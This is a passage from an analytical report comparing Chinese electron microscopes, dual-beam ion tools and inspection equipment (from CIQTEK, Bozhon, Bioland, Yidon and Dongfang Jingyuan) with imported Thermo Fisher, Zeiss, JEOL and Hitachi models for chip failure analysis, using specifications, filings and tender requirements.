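Suzhou Bozhon Instrument Technology introduced a 200-kilovolt model, the BZ-F200, earlier, in 2025. UA.News describes it as commercial, while *Китай запустил серийный выпуск электронного микроскопа с разрешением 0,1 нм* (2026) refers to a prototype. Both descriptions could be accurate if Bozhon has offered the model for sale but built only a few. Neither article gives a price or a buyer for either company's 200-kilovolt TEM, so chip laboratories may not have bought any yet.

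Bioland has moved further towards biology. On 21 November 2026, it and two other Guangzhou institutes launched the TH-F120C, which images frozen samples. Global Times' *China unveils homegrown 120kV cryo-electron microscope built on HarmonyOS, breaking foreign monopoly* (2026) reports that the team has completed a prototype, demonstrated it in several applications, and is targeting institutes that screen biological samples. The microscope does not itself advance chip analysis, but some of its engineering, such as the electron source and the high-voltage supply, could carry over to other TEMs.

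### Yidon and KYKY

Yidon Technologies spun out of the Suzhou Institute of Biomedical Engineering and Technology in April 2022 (Yidon Technologies, 2026). In 2023 it launched a field-emission SEM with funding from the National Key R&D Program. It raised a small round in 2024 and a Series A by early 2026, when it moved to a larger factory in a medical-devices park. Its products now include a desktop SEM, a higher-resolution field-emission model and software that uses AI to run the microscope.

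Yidon also sells a dual-beam that cuts with argon ions, which it calls the world's first. Thermo Fisher's Helios 5 Hydra, which Westlake University bought in the same year, can also cut with argon, so Yidon's claim must depend on a narrower definition. Yidon markets its latest argon model for analysing very large areas of material, which suits studies of metals or batteries better than cutting a lamella through one chosen transistor. The company's profile lists no sales, revenue or customers, and its location and origins suggest it will sell mostly to researchers for now.

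KYKY, a Beijing company that grew out of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has built SEMs since the 1970s and is known mainly for basic tungsten-filament models and vacuum equipment. Despite this long history, Chinese brands had only about 5 to 10 percent of the market in 2018, so buyers must have been choosing imports over the available Chinese instruments.

The 26 brands Guanyan counted in the 2025 SEM tenders presumably include a few more Chinese makers, as well as the foreign brands. The average brand won only about 70 million yuan of business. Many of the smaller Chinese companies probably depend on grants and investors.

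### Inspection tools for chip plants

Besides failure analysis, chip plants use electron beams to check wafers between production steps. The in-line tools that do this load whole wafers automatically and don't cut them. They measure line widths, look for defects, or take closer images of defects that a faster tool has flagged. The plant can then send a suspicious wafer to its failure-analysis laboratory.

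Dongfang Jingyuan Microelectronics makes electron-beam inspection and measurement tools for chip plants, and software that helps the plants improve yield. According to Zhitong Finance's *Dongfang Jingyuan Science and Technology Innovation Board's IPO has been inquired* (2026), the company's electron-beam defect inspection tool was the first that a Chinese company developed and proved in a plant, and has been in mass production for more than five years. The latest versions of its line-width and defect-review SEMs have won batch orders from a buyer that the prospectus calls "customer G". A high-voltage SEM is still on trial. The company says its tools match mainstream foreign equipment, but repeat orders would be better evidence of this than its own test results.

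Dongfang Jingyuan has better access to chip plants than CIQTEK but much weaker finances:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 191 million yuan | 375 million yuan | 317 million yuan |
| Net loss | 239 million yuan | 150 million yuan | 478 million yuan |
| Debts as a share of assets | 44% | 52% | 82% |

In 2025 the company lost about 1.5 yuan for every yuan of revenue. In July 2026 the Shanghai exchange was reviewing the company's application to list and raise 2.5 billion yuan, nearly three times what CIQTEK raised. The company warns that it could run short of cash if growth is slower than expected, customers pay late or banks cut its credit. The chip-plant market seems expensive to enter, probably because each plant tests a tool for a long time before ordering more. This may be why most laboratory microscope makers have started with universities.

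In-line tools inspect unfinished wafers, so they would be of little direct use to a state laboratory taking apart an AI chip. They matter mainly for yield and for the pool of Chinese engineers who know how to design electron columns.

The Chinese makers of both kinds of equipment still have small sales compared with imports. CIQTEK and Dongfang Jingyuan together had revenue of about 980 million yuan ($136 million) from all their products in 2025, less than a fifth of what China spent on imported electron microscopes and related instruments in 2022.

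## Chinese and imported electron microscopes compared

CIQTEK's best SEMs match good imported ones in published resolution. Chinese TEMs are further behind. Two companies have launched a 200-kilovolt model, but neither appears to sell the 300-kilovolt, aberration-corrected kind that shows individual columns of atoms most clearly. Nearly all the resolution figures come from the makers, who publish much less about stability and speed, which chip laboratories depend on heavily.

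### Published resolution of SEMs

The table below compares four CIQTEK SEMs with four imported ones.

| Model | Resolution at 15 kV | Resolution at 1 kV | Electron source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIQTEK SEM3300 | 2.5 nm (at 20 kV) | 5 nm | Tungsten filament |
| CIQTEK SEM5000 | 1.0 nm | 1.5 nm | Schottky |
| CIQTEK SEM5000Pro | 0.7 nm | 1.1 nm | Schottky |
| CIQTEK SEM5000X | 0.6 nm | 1.0 nm | Schottky |
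| Hitachi SU7000 | 0.8 nm | 0.9 nm | Field emission |
| Thermo Fisher Apreo S | – | 1.0 nm | Field emission |
| Thermo Fisher Verios 5 XHR | Below 1 nm | Below 1 nm | Schottky with energy filter |
| Zeiss GeminiSEM 560 | – | Below 1 nm | Field emission |

The figures for the SEM5000X and SEM5000Pro come from CIQTEK's product pages, *Ultra-High Res FESEM* and *FESEM*, and those for the basic SEM3300 come from a brochure by CIQTEK (2026). A trade directory lists the older SEM5000 under *Field Emission Scanning Electron Microscope SEM5000*. The figures for the imported microscopes come from New Mexico State University's *SU7000 Field Emission Scanning Electron Microscope*, Thermo Fisher Scientific's *Apreo SEM* and its product page for the Verios, and ZEISS's *蔡司 GeminiSEM 系列*.

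CIQTEK has improved the resolution of its field-emission microscopes at 1 kilovolt from 1.5 nm to 1.0 nm over three models. Its SEM5000X has better resolution than Hitachi's SU7000 at 15 kilovolts but slightly worse resolution at 1 kilovolt.

Differences of 0.1 nm mean little, however. The trade directory entry *FESEM Field Emission Scanning Electron Microscope SEM5000Pro* lists resolutions of 0.8 nm and 1.2 nm, while CIQTEK's page lists 0.7 nm and 1.1 nm. CIQTEK may have improved the column or changed its test method. Its brochure also advertises "40%+ R&D Investment" without explaining what the percentage refers to, though the company's accounts put research at 17 percent of revenue in 2025.

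Tenders are a poor guide to the price of particular models because they usually set a budget for a type of instrument. CIQTEK asks customers to request a quote. The closest guide to prices is two Nanjing Forestry University budgets for field-emission SEMs, of 3.45 million and 3.5 million yuan.

### Why chip work needs low voltage

At 15 kilovolts, electrons travel up to about 3 micrometres into silicon, according to a standard range formula. At 1 kilovolt they travel about 30 nm, roughly the distance between neighbouring fins on a 5 nm chip, so nearly all of the signal comes from the top layer. At 15 kilovolts, some electrons bounce back from deep inside and knock others out of the surface, often far from where the beam entered, which blurs the image.

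Low voltage also helps with insulators, which fill the space between a chip's wires. A fast beam leaves charge in an insulator, and the charge deflects the beam and distorts the image. Near 1 kilovolt, about as many electrons leave the surface as arrive, so little charge builds up. CIQTEK says the SEM5000Pro can image non-conducting samples directly at low voltage, with less damage.

A slow beam is harder to focus because its electrons' energies vary more relative to the beam energy, and a magnetic lens focuses each energy at a different distance. Electrons leave a Schottky gun with energies typically spread over a little less than one electronvolt. As a fraction of beam energy, that spread is 15 times larger at 1 kilovolt than at 15 kilovolts. Thermo Fisher's Verios has a monochromator, which filters out electrons whose energy is too far from the average. Other makers send the beam down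 the column at high speed and slow it just before it reaches the sample.

CIQTEK's SEM5000X uses this second method, called beam deceleration, in the lens and, as an optional extra, through a voltage applied to the sample stage. CIQTEK doesn't say whether its figure of 1.0 nm at 1 kilovolt requires both, whereas Thermo Fisher specifies the same figure for the Apreo S without extra deceleration. This matters for chip work because a voltage on the sample stage works best with a flat sample, and a cross-section has a sharp edge. CIQTEK recommends in-lens deceleration for cross-sections and irregular surfaces.

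A resolution of 1 nm is enough for much of the work on current Chinese chips. The gaps between the narrowest wires on SMIC's N+3 process are about 9 to 11 nm wide, so a bridge between two wires would span about ten times the claimed resolution.

### What the resolution figure leaves out

Makers usually measure an SEM's resolution on gold particles scattered over carbon. Gold sends back many more electrons than carbon does, so the particles' edges look unusually sharp. A chip surface has much weaker contrast. The operator may need a larger beam current to see anything, and a larger current widens the spot. The advertised resolution is therefore close to the best the instrument can do.

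CIQTEK's specifications for the SEM5000X and SEM5000Pro omit drift rate and beam-current stability, the most serious omission for chip work. Both models have a mechanical stage that moves 110 mm in each horizontal direction. The Verios has piezo-driven stages, which can make finer adjustments because they are moved by a crystal that responds to voltage. An engineer who wants to watch a needle land on a transistor contact would need to test the drift of a CIQTEK microscope before buying it.

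The SEM5000X comes with two detectors for the low-energy electrons that show a surface's shape. The backscatter detector, which makes copper stand out from the insulator, and the X-ray detector are optional. A chip laboratory would probably buy both, so a comparison using the basic SEM5000X's price would understate the laboratory's cost.

CIQTEK has begun to automate its microscopes. The SEM5000X can adjust brightness, focus and astigmatism correction automatically, and optional software measures line widths and pitches. Customers can also buy a programming interface to script repetitive imaging. Thermo Fisher offers a Python interface that lets the Verios run unattended, and Zeiss has software that aligns the beam automatically on the GeminiSEM 560. The three companies list similar features, but the lists don't include how often an automated run stops and waits for an operator.

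Uptime, the share of time an instrument is available for work, depends on how long the electron source lasts and how quickly an engineer can fix a fault. Chinese makers may have an advantage here with customers on the US Entity List, such as SMIC, because they can send an engineer without a US licence.

### Point resolution and information limit

TEM makers usually quote at least two resolution figures, which can differ by more than a factor of two. Point resolution is the finest detail an operator can interpret directly from an image, while the information limit is the finest detail that leaves any usable trace in the image.

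The gap exists because of a defect in round magnetic lenses called spherical aberration, which bends electrons too strongly when they pass far from the lens's centre. Coarse detail still comes through faithfully. Beyond a certain fineness the contrast reverses, so that atoms that should look dark look bright, and it keeps reversing as the detail gets finer. The point resolution marks the first reversal. At the best focus setting it is approximately

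d = 0.66 × (C × λ³)^¼

where C measures the lens's spherical aberration and λ is the electron wavelength, about 0.0025 nm at 200 kilovolts. If C is 1.3 mm, d is 0.25 nm, the figure that several 200-kilovolt TEMs share.

Software can recover some of the finer detail by combining images taken at different focus settings, but only down to the information limit. Beyond that, small fluctuations in the electrons' energy, the high voltage and the lens current blur the focus too much. If they spread the focus over a distance Δ, the limit is approximately √(πλΔ/2), where λ is the electron wavelength. At 200 kilovolts, a focus spread of about 3.7 nm gives a limit of 0.12 nm, and reaching 0.10 nm requires reducing the spread to about 2.5 nm. The information limit depends mainly on the electron source and power supplies, while point resolution depends mainly on the design of the lens.

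Some makers also quote a lattice or line resolution, the smallest spacing at which rows of atoms appear as stripes in an image. The operator can choose conditions that make the stripes easier to see, so this figure tends to overstate the instrument's performance.

A microscope with a point resolution of 0.25 nm can show silicon's most widely spaced planes of atoms, which are 0.31 nm apart, and so reveal a crystal defect in a fin. Engineers usually view a fin from a direction in which the columns of silicon atoms come in pairs about 0.14 nm apart, too close for this microscope to separate.

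### The sequence of Chinese TEMs

Bioland launched the 120-kilovolt TH-F120 on 20 January 2024. The launch report in Science and Technology Daily says its field-emission gun is brighter and steadier than the thermionic guns, which heat a filament or crystal until electrons escape, in imported models of the same class. If so, the TH-F120 has a better electron source than many foreign 120-kilovolt TEMs. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese company develops transmission electron microscope for chipmaking industry* says the new microscope has a thermal-emission gun, but this is probably a misreading of the comparison with imported models. The article also notes the lack of published specifications.

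Suzhou Bozhon followed with the 200-kilovolt BZ-F200 in June 2025. Its former parent, Bozhon Precision (博众精工, 2026), told the Shanghai Stock Exchange that the company built a prototype in 2022 and a second generation in 2024, and shipped the first commercial unit on 14 December 2025. In January 2026 it was still making the model in small trial batches, with capacity for 10 a year.

Bozhon Precision reported TEM contracts worth about 12 million yuan with a technology company in Henan and a dealer in Beijing. The normal price of its TEM is about 10 million yuan, but early customers pay less. It is probably cheaper than Henan Polytechnic University's Thermo Fisher Talos, which cost 13.99 million yuan with extras.

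The same filing lists an unnamed domestic competitor, evidently the maker of the TH-F120, with a 120-kilovolt TEM that resolves 0.3 nm and a 200-kilovolt model still being planned. Nine months later, CIQTEK launched the 200-kilovolt TEM-F200. Either CIQTEK moved quickly or Bozhon had underestimated its rival's progress. According to Báo Mới, CIQTEK announced the TEM-F120, a 120-kilovolt model for biology and materials science, the day after the launch.

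Bioland's cryogenic TH-F120C came next, in November 2026. Global Times reports an "information resolution" of 0.23 nm and says the team showed images with stripes of the same spacing. The comparable figure for the TEM-F200 is its information limit of 0.1 nm, not its point resolution of 0.25 nm. The TH-F120C's lower voltage explains part of the difference, which biologists accept because frozen proteins cannot withstand enough electrons to show finer detail.

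### Does the TEM-F200 match its foreign rivals?

On the two published numbers, it does. Báo Mới and UA.News both put the information limit of the leading American and Japanese 200-kilovolt models at about 0.11 to 0.12 nm, compared with 0.1 nm for CIQTEK's. The makers' and users' own specifications agree:

| | CIQTEK TEM-F200 | Bozhon BZ-F200 | Thermo Fisher Talos F200 series | JEOL JEM-F200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
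| Point resolution | 0.25 nm | 0.25 nm | 0.25 nm | 0.19–0.23 nm |
| Lattice resolution | – | 0.14 nm | 0.10 nm | 0.10 nm |
| Information limit | 0.10 nm | – | 0.11–0.12 nm | 0.12 nm |
| Scanning resolution | – | – | 0.14–0.16 nm | 0.14–0.16 nm |
| Electron source | Field emission | Schottky | Schottky or cold | Cold |

The Talos figures come from a Thermo Fisher Scientific datasheet and from *High-resolution Transmission Electron Microscope*, an entry by HKUST(GZ), a university in Guangzhou, for its own Talos. The JEM-F200 figures come from a product listing, Labcritics' *JEM-F200 Multipurpose Analytical S/TEM*. The JEM-F200 has a range of point resolutions because JEOL sells a high-resolution version at 0.23 nm and an ultra-high-resolution version at 0.19 nm, according to Ipros' *JEM-F200 多機能電子顕微鏡*, a Japanese dealer's page. Even the 0.23 nm version has slightly better point resolution than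 the Chinese models.

The foreign makers' figures are upper limits that every instrument should meet. CIQTEK presented its figure at a launch, and it is unclear from the news reports whether it is a guarantee or the best result from one machine. The reports mention no independent measurement. If the 0.1 nm figure came from stripes in an image, it should be compared with the 0.10 nm lattice resolution of the Talos and the JEM-F200, which it would only match.

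CIQTEK's claimed information limit of 0.10 nm for the TEM-F200 would be easier to believe with a cold field-emission gun than with a Schottky gun. Reports of the launch call it a field-emission microscope without saying which type of gun it uses. Thermo Fisher specifies a limit of 0.11 nm for the Talos F200i with a cold gun and 0.12 nm with a Schottky gun, because electrons from a cold gun vary less in energy. To reach 0.10 nm with a Schottky gun, CIQTEK would need steadier electronics or a better lens than Thermo Fisher's, which would be surprising for a company's first 200-kilovolt TEM.

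Bozhon claims that its high-voltage supply and lens current are each stable to one part per million. Combining these figures with the energy spread of a typical Schottky gun and an ordinary lens, the formula above gives a rough estimate of 0.12 nm for the information limit, in line with the Schottky Talos. Yet Bozhon claims a lattice resolution of only 0.14 nm, so something else, such as vibration, may be limiting it. The filing also says the BZ-F200's 0.14 nm far surpasses domestic competitors, but oddly cites the 0.6 nm resolution of CIQTEK's SEM5000 series. Those are SEMs, which always have a coarser resolution than a good TEM.

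It is also unclear whether either Chinese 200-kilovolt model has a scanning transmission mode (STEM). In this mode, the instrument focuses the beam to a fine point, moves it across the lamella and records the electrons that pass through at each position. Heavy atoms scatter more electrons to the side, so the hafnium in a gate insulator stands out against silicon. The same scan produces the X-ray maps of elements that chip analysts use to tell a copper bridge from a tungsten one. A TEM without STEM would therefore be of limited use for modern chip analysis. Bozhon's comparison with Thermo Fisher covers magnification and tilt but has no scanning figure, though the company offers an X-ray attachment. Reports of the TEM-F200's launch explain STEM in general but don't say that the new model has it.

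Gun brightness affects how long such maps take. According to Thermo Fisher Scientific's *Talos™ F200X G2 TEM*, the microscope's brightness at 200 kilovolts is 1.8 billion amperes per square centimetre per steradian with a Schottky gun and 2.4 billion with a cold gun. Bozhon claims 1 billion for its BZ-F200. A brighter gun puts more current into a spot of the same size, so a map with the same level of detail could take about twice as long on the BZ-F200.

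The Talos F200i datasheet also specifies sample drift of at most 0.5 nm a minute. At that rate, the sample could move 2.5 nm during a five-minute map, more than the estimated 2 nm radius at the top of an N+3 fin, so software has to correct for drift even on a good instrument. Neither Bozhon's filing nor the reports on the TEM-F200 give a drift rate.

Thermo Fisher also sells a version for chip companies, the Talos F200E. In *TALOS F200E TEM*, the company describes it as a low-distortion instrument for repeatable, high-volume analysis of semiconductor devices. Low distortion matters when engineers measure a transistor's shape from the image. Bozhon Precision concedes that Chinese TEMs are mostly confined to low-end and mid-range research and entry-level industrial work, and that it has yet to win the trust of leading chip companies.

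### Aberration-corrected instruments

An aberration corrector is a set of magnetic lenses with six or more poles, whose errors cancel the spherical aberration of the main lens. It brings the point resolution close to the information limit, so the operator can read atomic detail directly. A double-corrected TEM has one corrector for ordinary images and another that sharpens the scanning beam. The scanning corrector also lets the operator put more current into a tiny spot, which speeds up element mapping. Laboratories working on the newest transistors use these instruments, usually at 300 kilovolts, to examine layers a few atoms thick.

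In November 2023, 河南省政府采购网 (2023), Henan province's procurement site, published a tender for a 300-kilovolt, double-corrected TEM with a cold gun, a lattice resolution of 0.050 nm and a scanning resolution of 0.053 nm. The sample could drift by at most 0.5 nm a minute, and the gun had to run for at least 10 hours between cleanings. One of the detectors is listed as "Perfect Sight", a JEOL product name, which suggests that the buyer already had a Japanese instrument in mind.

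No Chinese equivalent appears to be on sale. In January 2026 Bozhon was developing a 300-kilovolt TEM with a target resolution of 0.23 nm, no better than it claimed for its 200-kilovolt model. Its corrected TEM was still only planned, with a target resolution of 0.07 nm, coarser than the Henan buyer had asked for more than two years earlier. Bozhon listed its competitor's 300-kilovolt model as planned too. The filing covers only these two makers, and a research institute may have a corrected prototype that it does not mention. But Bozhon Precision, which had reason to present its subsidiary favourably, admitted to a generation gap with Thermo Fisher and JEOL in areas such as imaging single atoms.

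How much the gap matters depends on the fault. A copper bridge or a missing contact on a 7 nm chip is several nanometres across, and an ordinary 200-kilovolt TEM will show it if the lamella is good. A thin spot in the gate insulator may be only a few atoms deep, and an aberration-corrected microscope shows it much more clearly. Chinese laboratories can still do that work on imported microscopes as long as they can maintain them.

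### Evidence from users

The available user evidence of how well Chinese microscopes work consists mainly of a testimonial that CIQTEK published from a materials research centre at Xi'an Jiaotong University, which acquired an SEM4000, a field-emission model, in 2024. The centre's equipment manager, Fan Chuanwei, said that its resolution and stability "perfectly meet" the centre's needs, and that his colleagues published their first paper using it less than four months after installation. He also praised CIQTEK for building a video-recording module and custom adapters for the centre's experiments. His testimonial is weaker evidence than a comparison with an imported microscope on the same sample, which would be the best evidence.

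CIQTEK chose the testimonial, so it is weak evidence. The paper is better evidence because it shows that the instrument produced publishable results soon after delivery. But the experiments involve stretching, pressing and breaking small samples inside the microscope while recording what happens. They need a steady image and room for equipment, and would not test whether an SEM can find a broken wire on a 5 nm chip. CIQTEK also mentions that the centre has published more than 410 papers, but that count starts at the centre's founding, and most of the papers predate the SEM4000.

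Foreign laboratories may provide more independent tests of Chinese microscopes. CIQTEK's French distributor has an SEM4000Pro in its showroom, and its Spanish distributor runs workshops in Madrid on the tungsten-filament SEM3200. Researchers in both countries can try the microscopes on their own samples, and no procurement rule there favours Chinese models.

The Xi'an centre still uses imported microscopes. Its atomic-scale work relies on a 300-kilovolt Hitachi TEM and an aberration-corrected TEM.

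## Chinese and imported ion-beam and nanoprobing tools compared

CIQTEK's DB550 dual-beam has the same published ion-beam resolution as Zeiss's Crossbeam 350, and CIQTEK says the tool has cut a good TEM sample from a 5 nm chip. The DB550 is further behind in automation, and probably in the gentle final polishing of TEM samples. For the other tools, Chinese products are scarce or hard to identify, so the gap varies by tool and often cannot be given in years.

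| Tool | Chinese product | Gap with imported tools |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium dual-beam | CIQTEK DB500 and DB550 | Up to 0.5 nm in resolution at 30 kV; more than four years in automated lamella preparation |
| Plasma dual-beam | Yidon's argon model | Roughly four years in launch date; unclear whether a Chinese xenon model exists |
| Circuit-edit system | No dedicated system identified; CIQTEK offers its general instruments | Fewer gases, and no published edit on an advanced chip |
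| Nanoprober | None identified | Cannot be measured without a product to compare |
| Optical fault locator | None identified | Cannot be measured without a product to compare |

### What makes a good ion column

Makers rate an ion column mainly by the finest detail it resolves at 30 kilovolts, which shows how small a spot the beam can form. A small spot lets the operator place the edge of a cut within a few nanometres of a chosen transistor. But makers measure this figure at currents of around 1 picoampere, which remove material too slowly for practical cutting. Gallium ions at 30 kilovolts remove roughly 0.27 cubic micrometres of silicon per nanocoulomb of charge, so a 1-picoampere beam would need about an hour to remove one cubic micrometre. Operators therefore cut with thousands of times more current, which widens the spot.

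A 30-kilovolt beam also damages the surface of the lamella. Ions that graze its side knock silicon atoms out of position, leaving a disordered, or amorphous, layer about 20 nm deep. This happens on both faces, so a 40 nm lamella finished at 30 kilovolts could have no intact crystal left. At 5 kilovolts the layer shrinks to a few nanometres, so Thermo Fisher Scientific's *Scios 2 DualBeam 系统* recommends a low-energy final polish.

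The best imported instruments do little damage to the crystal. Covalent Metrology (2021), a Californian laboratory that prepares samples for chip companies, says its Helios 5 UX leaves an amorphous layer less than 1 nm thick. With such a layer on each face, a 20 nm lamella would keep at least 18 nm of good crystal. The 1 nm figure comes from a press release about a new purchase, so it is probably a best case.

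The final polish is difficult because ions, like electrons, are harder to focus at low voltage. Their energy spread, relative to the beam's energy, is 60 times larger at 500 volts than at 30 kilovolts. In its 2026 announcement of a new gallium column, Tescan says that the ion image becomes faint at low voltage and operators rely on experience to avoid cutting too far. The company says its column solves this problem, which is familiar to people who thin lamellae.

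### Published specifications of dual-beams

The DB550 figures below come from CIQTEK's brochure *DB550 Focused Ion Beam* (2025). Westlake University and Hunan University list the figures for their own Thermo Fisher instruments, and Westlake also lists those for its Crossbeam 350. The remaining figures come from Tescan's announcement, Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *Zeiss Auriga场发射电子束/聚焦离子束双束系统*, and *Carl Zeiss CrossBeam 550 Laser*, an entry from the Japanese materials institute NIMS.

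| Instrument | Ion-beam resolution at 30 kV | Highest ion current |
|---|---|---|
| CIQTEK DB550 | 3 nm | 65 nA |
| Thermo Fisher Helios 5 UX | 2.5 nm or better | – |
| Thermo Fisher Helios 5 CX | 4 nm | – |
| Zeiss Crossbeam 350 | 3.0 nm or better | 100 nA |
| Zeiss Crossbeam 550 Laser | about 3 nm | 100 nA |
| Zeiss Auriga | 2.5 nm or better | – |
| Tescan Amber 2 | – | 100 nA |

The resolution column is a poor way to rank these instruments. The Auriga is an older Zeiss model, yet its listed resolution matches that of the Helios 5 UX. The Helios 5 CX has nominally worse resolution than the DB550, but Hunan University describes it as highly automated and able to prepare samples at several sites in one run. The makers may also measure resolution differently.

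Low-voltage performance would be a better comparison, but CIQTEK doesn't publish it. The ion beams of the DB550, Helios 5 CX and Crossbeam 550 all go down to 0.5 kilovolts, which doesn't show how well they focus at that voltage. Foreign makers give low-voltage performance more attention. ZEISS's *蔡司 Crossbeam 产品系列* presents it as a particular advantage of the company's ion column when preparing lamellae, and Thermo Fisher Scientific's datasheet for the Scios 3C, a dual-beam for chip laboratories, includes images taken at 5 and 2 kilovolts.

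The DB550's lower maximum current adds little time to preparing a lamella. At the removal rate above, digging 1,200 cubic micrometres of silicon on either side of the lamella would take about 70 seconds at 65 nanoamperes and 45 seconds at 100 nanoamperes. The difference is larger for deep cuts. A sloping trench 100 micrometres wide, 100 long and 50 deep would take about four hours on the DB550 and two and a half on a 100-nanoampere instrument.

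CIQTEK specifies at least 1,000 hours between changes of the ion source and 72 hours of uninterrupted operation. A university running the beam eight hours a day would change the source about twice a year, while a chip plant running it 20 hours a day would change it every seven weeks. The brochure describes the manipulator, which lifts out the lamella, and the gas injector, which deposits the protective strip, as integrated, but CIQTEK's product page, *FIB-SEM*, lists both as optional. A laboratory needs both to make a lamella in the usual way, so a fair price comparison includes them.

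The DB550's predecessor, the DB500, also has a gallium column, with 24 ports for accessories. BestScope advertises a very similar instrument, the *BDB-500 Focused Ion Beam Scanning Electron Microscope*, with the same 3 nm ion resolution as the DB550. BestScope doesn't identify the manufacturer, and the name suggests a rebranded DB500, so the BDB-500 is poor evidence of another Chinese design.

The DB550 was working by October 2024, when CIQTEK demonstrated it live at China's national electron microscopy conference in Dongguan (CIQTEK, 2024). The company has since installed one at an electron microscope centre in South Korea. Published work from that centre would be more useful for judging the tool than CIQTEK's own demonstrations, because the Korean researchers have no stake in the company's success.

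### The 5 nm demonstration

The chips named in the DB550 brochure are much older than those in current AI hardware, and the most advanced is a 28 nm chip with copper wiring. CIQTEK has since said, in an undated article, that it used the DB550 to prepare a sample from a 5 nm chip, with a high current for the rough cut and a low voltage for the polish, and then examined the sample in a TEM. It reports intact fins, sharply defined layers and no detectable amorphous damage to the silicon.

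If CIQTEK's description is accurate, the DB550 can make a usable lamella from a 5 nm chip. This is plausible because a 3 nm ion beam is fine enough and 5 nm phone processors are easy to buy. But CIQTEK doesn't name any outside laboratory that checked the result, or give the chip's identity, the lamella's thickness, the polishing voltage or the time the work took. The article gives fin pitches as just a few nanometres, although the fin pitch on TSMC's N5 is 28 nm, so the writer may not have been one of the engineers.

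The claim about damage deserves the most caution. CIQTEK says in its summary that there is "zero amorphization", while Covalent Metrology claims only that the damaged layer is thinner than 1 nm for one of Thermo Fisher's best dual-beams. An ordinary TEM image is also a weak test, because the damaged layers lie on the two faces of the lamella and appear as a faint haze over the crystal. To measure them, engineers normally cut a second slice across the first and look at the layers from the side. CIQTEK doesn't mention doing this.

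The difficulty also depends on the direction of the cut. A slice across the fins shows many of them side by side, and a small error in position matters little because each fin looks much the same along its length. A slice along a particular fin has to isolate it from its neighbours, which leaves far less room for error. CIQTEK's description of the fins suggests a cut across them, which is easier, but the company doesn't state the direction.

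One good sample is also weak evidence of the success rate. If only 30 percent of attempts on a machine produced a good lamella, an engineer who tried ten times would still have a 97 percent chance of getting at least one to photograph. That success rate would be enough for a brochure, and possibly for a state laboratory with plenty of identical chips, but it would be unacceptable to a failure-analysis laboratory whose customer has returned a single faulty unit.

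Chip plants also need to prepare samples quickly. If an operator needs two hours to cut each lamella by hand, a dual-beam makes 10 in a 20-hour day. The plant would then need 10 to 20 dual-beams to supply one fast TEM with 100 to 200 lamellae a day. Software that cuts lamellae overnight without an operator sharply reduces the number of dual-beams needed.

Imported instruments have had software for automated sample preparation for years. Hall (2020), in *Versatile Thermo Scientific Helios 5 PFIBs enable materials and life sciences research*, relays Thermo Fisher's claim to have made the first fully automated instrument of its kind, which could also polish at 500 volts. Tescan advertises unattended overnight preparation at several sites, and ZEISS offers recipes that users and laboratories can share. The automatic functions CIQTEK lists for its DB550 are brightness and contrast, focus and astigmatism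 correction. The DB550 brochure shows lamella preparation in eight steps but mentions no software that carries them out. CIQTEK offers to help laboratories develop recipes for new process nodes.

### What university buyers demand

Fujian University of Technology has published two versions of a specification for a gallium dual-beam, one stricter than the other. The table compares both with the DB550's published figures. A dash marks a requirement not compared here.

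| Requirement | Stricter version | Looser version | CIQTEK DB550 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ion-beam resolution at 30 kV | 2.5 nm | 3 nm | 3 nm |
| Electron-beam resolution at 15 kV | 0.6 nm | 0.9 nm | 0.9 nm |
| Electron-beam resolution at 1 kV | 1.5 nm | 1.7 nm | 1.6 nm |
| Highest ion current | 100 nA | 100 nA | 65 nA |
| Ion source life | 1,000 hours | 1,500 hours | 1,000 hours |
| Angle between the two beams | 52° at most | – | 54° |
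| Highest stage tilt | 90° | – | 70° |
| Gas injectors | Two | – | One |

The DB550 meets all three resolution requirements in the looser version. The university marked these with a star, which in Chinese tenders usually means a bid must meet them. The DB550 misses the requirements for current and source life, but these have no star, so CIQTEK could probably still bid and lose some points. The DB550 would fail the stricter version on almost every line in the table.

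Some of these shortfalls are minor. A stage that tilts to 70 degrees can still turn the sample to face an ion column at 54 degrees, and few users would notice a two-degree difference in the angle between the beams. The missing gas injector matters more because the university wants to deposit tungsten and carbon from separate injectors that it can operate and replace independently. It also wants a small argon beam to clean the sample's surface.

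The stricter version also specifies AutoTEM 5, Thermo Fisher's software for making lamellae, along with automatic trenching, thinning and low-voltage polishing, and a way to undo steps without refocusing. No other maker can supply AutoTEM, and by Westlake's figures the Crossbeam 350 would also miss the resolution requirement. The university seems to have written the specification around a Thermo Fisher instrument. Notice 34 now forbids buyers from specifying a brand, so a Chinese competitor could object to the AutoTEM requirement in a new tender.

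CIQTEK does meet several of the other demands in the stricter version. The DB550's stage travels exactly the required distance in each direction, and the ion beam runs for the required 72 hours. CIQTEK also developed its own manipulator and gas injector, and the microscope's software controls both, as the university wants. The university plans to work mainly on ceramics, steel and aluminium alloys. If it wants more automation than the DB550 offers for those materials, a chip laboratory is likely to want that automation even more.

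### Plasma ion sources

Plasma sources matter more for large AI chips than for phone chips, because engineers may have to cut through a multi-die package. At the removal rate used above, Thermo Fisher's 2.5-microampere xenon column would dig the four-hour trench in about six minutes. Plasma sources also leave no gallium in the sample, but they are less precise. Westlake University lists a resolution of 10 nm at 30 kilovolts for its Helios 5 Hydra, about four times coarser than that of its gallium Helios.

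CIQTEK's dual-beams use only gallium. The nearest Chinese product is Yidon's argon dual-beam, which reached the market around 2024, roughly four years after the Hydra. Argon removes heavy metals such as copper less efficiently than xenon, and it is unclear whether any Chinese company sells a xenon model.

A laser could do some of the same work as a plasma source. Westlake's Crossbeam 350 and NIMS's Crossbeam 550 both have a femtosecond laser, which fires extremely short pulses to remove material quickly before the ion beam takes over. A Chinese laboratory without a plasma source could open the package with a separate laser cutter and then finish on a DB550. The laboratory would have to find the same spot again after moving the sample, but the extra time is not a serious obstacle when working on a few chips.

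### Circuit-edit systems

A circuit edit requires one gas to deposit metal, another to deposit an insulator, and others to speed up cutting in one material but not the next. Imported general-purpose dual-beams in China already have most of these. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's Auriga has gases for depositing platinum, tungsten, carbon and silicon dioxide, as well as xenon difluoride, which etches silicon quickly. Westlake's Crossbeam 350 has a similar set, with water vapour instead of the silicon dioxide gas.

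The DB550 has a single gas injector, which is a handicap in circuit editing. CIQTEK says the injector can supply various gases, but an engineer who needs three in one edit would have to change them partway through or fit a different system. Thermo Fisher's dedicated circuit-edit systems avoid this problem. Such machines also align the ion image with the chip's design files so that the operator can find a buried wire.

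GigaDevice's agreement with CIQTEK, as Huatai quotes it, lists circuit editing as a possible use of CIQTEK's products, but it doesn't name a model or describe an edit made with them.

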